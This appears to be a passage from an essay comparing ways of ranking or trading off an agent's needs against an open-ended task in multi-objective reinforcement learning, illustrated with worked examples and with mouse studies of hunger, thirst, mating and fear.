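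To test whether smoothness itself helped, Smith and colleagues rounded the values before applying the function, which turned the smooth curve into steps. In BreakableBottles, rounding the safety values to whole numbers lowered the training score from about 6.6 to 4.1. This supports their explanation that an agent learns faster when every small improvement counts. But in UnbreakableBottles, the same rounding raised the score slightly, from 27.9 to 28.8. Rounding to multiples of 100 hurt performance much more in some cases, but it erases nearly all the information in rewards this small, so those results are weak evidence about thresholds.

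None of these four environments forces an agent to leave a need unmet, because each has a route that achieves the task without lasting damage. They test how ranking and smooth functions affect learning, but not which is better in a case like the 10-hour day.

### How much task reward buys a shortfall

The main argument for ranking is that a smooth function lets the agent accept a shortfall if the task reward is large enough. The next table shows how much task reward offsets a shortfall in one need, starting from no shortfall and no task reward. It compares SFELLA with two other functions that Smith and colleagues tested. SEBA squares the shortfall and counts task reward in full. ELA uses 1 − e^(−X) for both, so task reward can never contribute more than 1 point.

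| Shortfall | SFELLA | SEBA | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 1 | No amount is enough |
| 2 | 594 | 4 | No amount is enough |
| 3 | 194 million | 9 | No amount is enough |

SFELLA penalizes a large shortfall so heavily that few task rewards could outweigh it. It penalizes a small shortfall only lightly, however, and a small shortfall can still be fatal. Suppose the agent with 10 hours earns 10 coins per hour of work. Its best plan is now to work for about 14 minutes, earning about 2 coins, and end the day with 4.89 units each of food and water. If a level below 5 is fatal, working for those coins kills it. The ranked agent would ignore the coins, but in this case it would also die, of thirst.

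The gain on another objective needed to offset a shortfall also depends on the units. If the designer measures food in units half as large, a shortfall of 1 becomes 2, and the gain needed under SFELLA rises from 4.6 to 594. Smith and colleagues propose a separate scaling factor for each objective but didn't implement it.

Of the three functions, SEBA seems to suit a need best, because Smith and colleagues designed its safety term for quantities such as the distance from a set point. But it also protects the need least when the task offers a large reward. We can't conclude much from its poor results in the four environments, because it requires a safety reward that never rises above zero, and these environments give the agent a positive one for putting things right.

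ELA removes the problem by limiting how much the task can contribute. Smith and colleagues tested the drawbacks of this limit in a simpler world similar to Pihlakas's, with food, drink and gold. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 units of food and removes 0.09 of drink. Each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 units of drink and removes 0.018 of food. Each step on the gold tile removes 0.018 units of food and 0.09 of drink. They compared SFELLA with Rolf's earlier function MORE, which differs from ELA only by a constant and produces the same behaviour.

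When the gold tile gave 1.6 units per step, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps there, and the MORE agent spent 40. As the yield rose, the MORE agent visited the tile more often at first, but less often once the yield passed a value between 0.2 and 0.4, because it already had about as much gold as it could benefit from. An agent whose task reward is bounded in this way may protect its needs well, but it spends less time on its task when the yield is high.

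The SFELLA agent collected nearly 100 units of gold per 1,000 steps while losing about 2 units in food and drink. Smith and colleagues regard this as a success, but the loss is serious if the agent has to keep meeting its needs over time, because it accumulates. A robot whose battery held 10 units and lost 2 every 1,000 steps would run out after 5,000 steps. Given the gains and losses on each tile, an agent can spend at most about 2.9% of its steps on gold without letting food or drink run down, and the SFELLA agent spent 5.2%.

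Nothing dies in this environment, and the agent's record of past food and drink fades by 1% per step, so a slow loss never adds up to a large one in that record. If the agent had applied the function to its actual levels, the growing penalty would eventually have made it eat and drink again. The experiment had no thresholded agent, so it doesn't show whether ranking would have done better.

Critics object that ranking drops lower needs too suddenly. Suppose food ranks above water, both thresholds are 6, and an agent has 5.9 units of food and 1 of water. Under TLO, it eats. Under SFELLA, it drinks, because a little more water is worth about 134 times as much as the same amount of food. Smith and colleagues add that living things prioritize the resources they need most at the time. They also argue that thresholds are hard to set in advance, and that a priority that fades gradually may fit our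 values better than one that vanishes at a fixed level.

### Putting the needs in one tier

A designer can avoid both sides' main objections by ranking the needs together above the task without ranking them against each other. In the discussion of the essay by Smith and colleagues, the same co-author suggests putting safety objectives in one set and performance objectives in another, then using a smooth function within each set and a lexicographic order between the two. The co-author suggests this because a long ranking becomes unwieldy.

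For the agent with 10 hours, this gives 5 units each of food and water, no matter how many coins the work pays. The tier needs a threshold slightly below a perfect score, as does the penalty for being out of range.

Another way to score the tier is by its least-satisfied need, an approach Smith and colleagues call maximin. The agent makes its largest shortfall as small as possible before considering work. This rule also gives 5, 5 and 0 with 10 hours, and 6, 6 and 2 with 14.

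Comparing plans by their largest shortfall fails when the agent can do nothing about one need. Suppose the agent needs warmth instead of water. Going without warmth is unpleasant but not fatal, and the agent has no way to warm up, so its largest shortfall is 6 whatever it does. All plans tie, so the agent works for 10 hours and starves. The designer can prevent this by having the agent compare the next-largest shortfalls when the largest are equal. The agent then gathers 6 units of food and works for 4 hours.

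A need the agent can barely meet is worse than one it can't meet at all, because the plans no longer tie. Suppose an hour of rubbing its hands brings the agent 0.01 units of warmth. Under the worst-off rule, it spends 9.9 hours rubbing its hands and ends with about 0.1 units each of food and warmth. With SFELLA's penalties in the tier, it spends more than 5 hours on warmth and ends with 4.66 units of food, still too little to survive. If food ranks first, the agent gathers 6 units and survives. Treating needs as equals works only if they are equally important and the agent can meaningfully improve each one.

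A designer can also stay within TLO and list each need twice, first with the level required for survival and then with the preferred level:

1. food, with a threshold of 5
2. water, with a threshold of 5
3. food, with a threshold of 6
4. water, with a threshold of 6
5. work

With 10 hours, the agent ends with 5, 5 and 0. With 11 it ends with 6, 5 and 0, and with 14 it ends with 6, 6 and 2. If the designer mistakenly sets the third threshold at 11, the agent with 10 hours still survives because it meets both survival thresholds first. But the designer has to know the fatal levels, and doubling the number of ranked needs makes the agent harder to train.

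Having many needs causes problems even when they are all in a single tier. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas point out that with dozens of objectives, almost every action makes something worse, so an agent following a strict rule will usually do nothing. An action with an independent 10% chance of harming each of 30 objectives has only about a 4% chance of harming none.

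### Finding the needs that can be met together

An agent could find out which needs it can meet before it divides its time. Tercan and Prabhu observe that if all the thresholds can be met at once, their order doesn't affect the best policy, and the problem becomes an ordinary constrained one. If they can't all be met, the main problem is to find the largest k for which the k most important needs can be met together.

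Suppose a robot has 12 hours and needs 6 for charging, 4 for cooling, 5 for repairs and 2 for backing up its data, in that order of priority. The search solves one constrained problem after another:

| Needs included | Hours required | Possible in 12 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Charging | 6 | Yes |
| Charging, cooling | 10 | Yes |
| Charging, cooling, repairs | 15 | No |

So k is 2. Adding another need cannot make an impossible set possible, so the search can stop here. For the same reason, the robot could use binary search, which starts in the middle of the list and discards half the remaining possibilities after each test. With 16 needs, testing them in order can require solving 16 constrained problems, while binary search requires at most 5.

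The search finds the longest run of needs the robot can meet from the top of the list, which may not be the largest set it can meet. After charging and cooling, the robot has 2 hours left. Under TLO, it uses them on repairs it can't finish, although it could have completed the backup in that time. If a half-finished repair is useless, the robot should skip repairs and do the backup.

The search doesn't help the agent with 10 hours either. It finds that the agent can meet its food threshold but not both thresholds, so k is 1 and the agent still ends with 6 units of food and 4 of water. But a designer who learns from the search that the two thresholds are incompatible can lower them to 5.

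In these examples, simple arithmetic shows what is impossible. A designer who knows every transition probability and reward can also use linear programming to determine whether any policy meets a given set of thresholds on expected returns. An agent that learns by trial and error has no such test, so if it fails to find such a policy, it may only need more training.

Repeated attempts help only if the method is reliable. Tercan and Prabhu's projection method found a good policy in 4 of 10 runs on a maze where one existed. An agent with the same success rate on an attainable set of needs would fail five independent attempts in a row about 8% of the time. It would then wrongly conclude that the set was impossible and give up a need it could have met. Testing the needs in order has an advantage over binary search here because the agent can start each test from a policy that already meets all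 but one of the needs being tested.

If its Q-values are too high, an agent may also make the opposite mistake and plan as though it can meet a need that is out of reach. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) identifies sensitivity to overestimation as a problem of value-based methods.

Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person for help when its cautious rule forbids an action that a plain sum would have chosen and it has no other usable plan. The agent holding two bottles would qualify. It could then learn from the answer whether its threshold was too strict, if someone answered before its needs ran out.

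## Hungry animals and models of drive: are needs ranked or traded?

Smith and colleagues argue that living things prioritize whatever they need most at the time. If so, a fixed ranking of needs describes animals poorly, even if it suits some robots. Experiments on mice can test this claim.

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty has a food deficit and a water deficit, each measured as the distance below a set point. If its needs were ranked in a fixed order with food first, it would eat until it was full before drinking anything. If the order shifted with the deficits, it would choose food or water, whichever it lacked more. In a graded trade-off, both needs would influence the choice, and enough food could make up for a lack of water, or the reverse.

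### Hunger against thirst

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) put mice in almost the same position as the ass between its two plates. They restricted the animals' food and water, held their heads still and placed two spouts within equal reach, one with water and one with salted liquid food. An odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse received whichever it licked first. On a third of the trials, a different odour signalled that neither was available. The results come from 15 mice over 22 sessions of hundreds of trials each.

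The mice made the same choice many times in a row and then suddenly switched. The lengths of these runs fit a process in which each choice has about a 6% chance of being the last in its run, so the average run is about 16 choices. Neither a fixed order nor a rule of serving the larger deficit first predicts this pattern. Under a fixed order, a mouse would switch once per session, after getting enough of one thing. Under the larger-deficit rule, it would even out its deficits and then alternate regularly.

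Hunger and thirst influenced the mice's choices only by changing the odds. Richman and colleagues scored the balance of needs from −1 (only hungry) to 1 (only thirsty). A half-point shift towards thirst raised the probability of choosing water by about 21 percentage points. But a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. When the two needs were about equal, mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. The researchers measured thirst at each moment by how much water the mouse went on to drink before it stopped, so the measure isn't independent of the choices it is supposed to explain.

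They also induced thirst by using light to activate neurons that normally respond to a lack of water. Hungry mice sometimes, but not always, switched from food to water during the ten seconds of stimulation. When they switched, they kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. This test used only two hungry mice, but it suggests that the same change in need can have different effects on different occasions.

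So the mice made a graded trade-off over a whole session, while sticking to one goal at any given moment. Richman and colleagues model the goal as a particle moving randomly in a landscape shaped by the needs, where noise occasionally pushes it from the food region into the water region. In their brain recordings, about 20% of neurons carried information about the next choice before the odour arrived, which supports the idea of a lasting goal. The robot that remembers whether it is charging or working has a simpler kind of lasting goal, though it switches at set levels rather than by chance, as the mouse does.

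### Hunger against mating and fighting

In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) tested hunger against social behaviour. They placed a second mouse in a male's home cage for 20 minutes and recorded what the resident male did each second. They tested the same males in five states: fed, after 18 hours without food, after 48 hours without food, fed with artificial hunger during the encounter, and fed with artificial hunger just before it. They produced artificial hunger by using light to activate AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal lacks food. They also tested mice as visitors to another male's cage. Most groups had 16 mice.

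| Mouse tested | Effect of hunger on social behaviour when food was present | Effect of the encounter on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Male at home with a receptive female | Less mating | Ate less at every level of hunger |
| Male at home with a weaker male | Less fighting after 48 hours or during stimulation | Little change |
| Receptive female in a male's cage | Less receptive after 48 hours | Ate less, but still more when hungry |
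| Weaker male in another male's cage | No change in defence or escape | Almost stopped eating |

The first row is hard to reconcile with a fixed order. Males that had gone without food for 48 hours ate less when a female was present, which would not happen if food ranked above mating. Hunger also reduced mating, which would not happen if mating ranked above food. The males ate more once the female had gone. Hungry males were also less likely to go from pursuing the female to mounting her, and more likely to continue eating once they had started.

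When there was no food in the cage, hunger made little difference to mating or fighting. This does little to show whether needs are ranked or traded, because an agent that ranked hunger first would behave the same way. If no action can reduce its hunger, all actions tie on food and it chooses by its next objective. Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, had already found that hunger often overrides rival motives only when food is accessible.

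The males that met a weaker male may not have had to choose between fighting and eating. Burnett and colleagues note that fights were much shorter than mating, which left most of the 20 minutes for eating.

The last row does look like a fixed order, with safety above food. Only one of the males placed in an occupied cage ate as many as five pellets. Few of them did even in an empty cage that another male had marked as his territory. Neither 48 hours without food nor artificial hunger changed this, although greater hunger might have.

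### Hunger against danger and pain

Other studies suggest that hunger can overcome fear when the danger is less immediate. In *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks*, De Araujo Salgado, Li and colleagues tested mice that had to look for food under threat from a predator. The mice searched less as the threat increased and more as their need for calories grew. This fits a graded trade-off rather than a fixed priority for either safety or food.

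*Agouti-related peptide neural circuits mediate adaptive behaviors in the starved state* notes that starving rodents will forage in places more exposed to predators. According to *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?*, a news feature on hunger research in The Transmitter, hungry vicuñas also sometimes accept a higher risk from pumas in order to eat.

The feature also describes unpublished work by Nicholas Betley's team that points to a threshold. When a mouse could smell a predator, it put food first only if the researchers activated enough of its hunger neurons, and the number needed varied between animals. This fits a ranking of needs that reverses when the deficit is large enough. But artificial activation may not match natural hunger, because stimulated AgRP neurons keep firing when food appears, whereas they normally quieten down.

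Hunger also seems to reduce fear itself. *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* tested mice in an open arena and on a raised maze with walled and exposed arms, two standard tests of anxiety. Mice that had gone 24 hours without food were less anxious than fed mice or mice that had fasted for 12 hours. Activating the hunger neurons made fed mice less anxious, and switching those neurons off weakened the effect of fasting. The importance of danger falls as hunger rises, which would not happen in an agent with fixed weights for food and danger.

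The evidence on pain is more mixed. The Transmitter reports a 2018 study in which Betley's team found that hungry mice spent less time licking an inflamed paw than other mice did. Hunger didn't change how they reacted to brief pain from heat or pressure, and that kind of pain suppressed their appetite. This resembles a ranking with brief pain first, then hunger, then lasting pain. That order makes sense for an animal, because pulling a foot away from something hot takes a moment, while resting until an injury heals could mean missing many meals.

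These experiments show that animals don't rank their motives in one fixed order. But none of them included anything like an endless supply of coins, so they didn't test whether animals put their needs ahead of open-ended work.

### Drive with more than one need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for each fall in its drive, explains how the agent can put the larger deficit first without any ranking. When there are several needs, Keramati and Gutkin combine the distances from their set points into a single drive:

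D(H) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Here h₁ is the level of the first need, h₁* is its set point, and H is the list of all the levels. With m = n = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set points. Keramati and Gutkin usually want n larger than m and m larger than 1, so that a unit of food is worth more to a hungrier animal.

Suppose n is 4 and m is 2. An animal is 4 units short of food and 2 short of water, and it can take in one unit of either at each step:

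| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive | Reward for eating | Reward for drinking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16.5 | 6.6 | 0.5 | Eat |
| 3 | 2 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 0.8 | Eat |
| 2 | 2 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either, say eat |
| 1 | 2 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | Drink |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Either |

The animal starts with food because its food deficit is larger, and it would have started with water if its water deficit had been larger. Taking the larger reward at each step gives the lowest possible drive after every step, so planning further ahead would not improve the result.

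The formula also makes each need reduce the value of satisfying the others. One unit of food brings a reward of 3 to an animal that is 2 units short of food and has enough water, but only 0.46 if the animal is also 4 units short of water. Keramati and Gutkin relate this effect to evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The effect also fits the males that mated less when they were hungry. When there was no food, mating could still have been their most rewarding option, even if hunger had lowered its value.

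The model fits the mice at the two spouts less well. Once the deficits are equal, it predicts frequent switching between food and water, because each unit of one makes the other more valuable. Adding randomness would make the switching irregular but would not produce runs of 16. The model explains why the larger need should have more influence, but something else must keep the animal on one goal. The brain may treat need and motivation separately. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* found that AgRP neurons track the need for food, while a different group of neurons tracks the motivation to eat.

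Animals also act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, rats received a distinctive cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response because its reward included the changes in drive over the following 24 hours. A rule that ranked needs by their present levels would not have triggered warming at the cue, because the temperature was still normal.

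Another simulation addressed the danger of learning by trial and error. An agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point, because each move away brought a punishment that made the same move less likely next time. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 steps each, the largest distance was 61, so a fatal limit of 60 would have killed at least one. The simulated task was also easier than a real robot's, because the agent could reverse any mistake at the next step and a robot far from its charger can't.

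### Where a task would enter

Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards that have a matching need. They call its extension to others, such as social rewards and novelty, a "key challenge". They do, however, add one term that has nothing to do with need, to explain why animals overeat very tasty food:

reward = D(before) − D(after) + T

T is the extra pleasure of the food. In the simulation, an agent with ordinary food settled at its set point, and one with tastier food of the same nutritional value settled above it. If the drive is the square of the distance from the set point and each portion adds K units, T has the same effect as raising the set point by T ÷ (2K). With K = 1 and T = 6, the agent eats as if its set point were 3 units higher.

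Coins could enter the formula in the same place. Suppose a robot's set point is 10 and collecting a coin uses 1 unit of energy. K is now −1, so a coin worth 6 has the same effect as lowering the set point to 7. If the robot considers only the immediate reward, it will go from 8 units to 7 for a coin, because its drive rises by only 5, but it won't go from 7 to 6, because its drive would rise by 7. A coin worth 60 lowers the effective set point to −20, so the robot will keep collecting coins until its battery is empty.

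Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily help. The formula penalises the robot for losing energy but not for staying low. Falling from 10 units to 1 brings a total penalty of 81, however long the robot then remains at 1. With γ = 0.99, an extra reward of 1 per step for ever is worth 100. A robot that could get this reward by living on 1 unit of energy would do so, even though any delay could leave it stranded. It would have some reason to avoid running out altogether, but that reason would come from the task rather than the need, because a dead robot collects no coins.

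A steeper drive, like the smooth functions designed for artificial agents, penalizes a large deficit more heavily but does not rule it out. Designers could also give the task a set point, but the robot would then stop working once it had enough coins.

A designer can instead use the drive to score a single tier of needs and rank that tier above the task. The ranked objective should be the drive itself, not the fall in drive, so that the robot is penalised for as long as its needs stay unmet. If n is 4 and m is 2, a limit of 16 on the drive allows one need to be 4 units from its set point when the others are fully met, or two needs to be about 3.4 units away each. The needs trade off against one another within the limit, but no number of coins can justify exceeding it.

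### A separate learner for each need

An agent that uses the combined drive learns from one reward, so it can't tell directly which need an action served. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) compared such agents with modular ones that had a separate learner for each need. The modular agent adds up the learners' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. No learner ranks above another, but a learner whose need is far from its set point can have more influence on the total.

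In simulations where agents had to keep several internal levels near their set points, the modular agents explored without a separate rule for trying random actions, coped better when the environment changed, and held up better as the number of needs increased. Dulberg and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to exploration. A learner pursuing its own need takes the agent to places where the other learners can discover something useful.

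The comparison supports keeping a separate Q-value for each need, as TLQ does. It doesn't test ranking, because both kinds of agent combined their needs without ranking them and neither had an open-ended task.

Adding Q-values can also bring back the problem of the ass. Suppose an agent stands between food and water, and whichever it doesn't choose disappears. Each is worth 10 to its own learner, and γ is 0.9. If each learner uses ordinary Q-learning, it values waiting as if the agent would go for its own resource at the next step:

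| Action | Food learner | Water learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the food | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to the water | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The agent waits, and at the next step the totals are the same. If food ranked strictly first, the agent would go to it at once. A homeostatic agent would grow hungrier and thirstier as it waited, which might eventually break the deadlock, but the example shows that treating needs equally also has risks.

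### Maslow's order

The best-known ranking of human needs comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943). It puts physiological needs such as food first, followed by safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, or fulfilling one's potential. A higher need becomes important once the lower ones are largely satisfied. Maslow did not intend the order to be strict. He suggested, with invented figures, that an average citizen might have satisfied 85% of their physiological needs, 70% of their need for safety and 50% of their need for love. His account is closer to a gradual shift in priorities than to TLO.

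*Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (Tay and Diener, 2011) tested the theory with survey data from 123 countries. In a University of Illinois News Bureau statement, Diener called the theory "largely correct" because people whose needs were better met were happier in cultures worldwide. But people could report good relationships and self-actualisation even when their basic and safety needs were not completely met, which doesn't fit a fixed order. The survey measured how people felt about their lives, not what they chose when they couldn't meet every need, so a hungry person with close friends might still choose a meal over seeing them.
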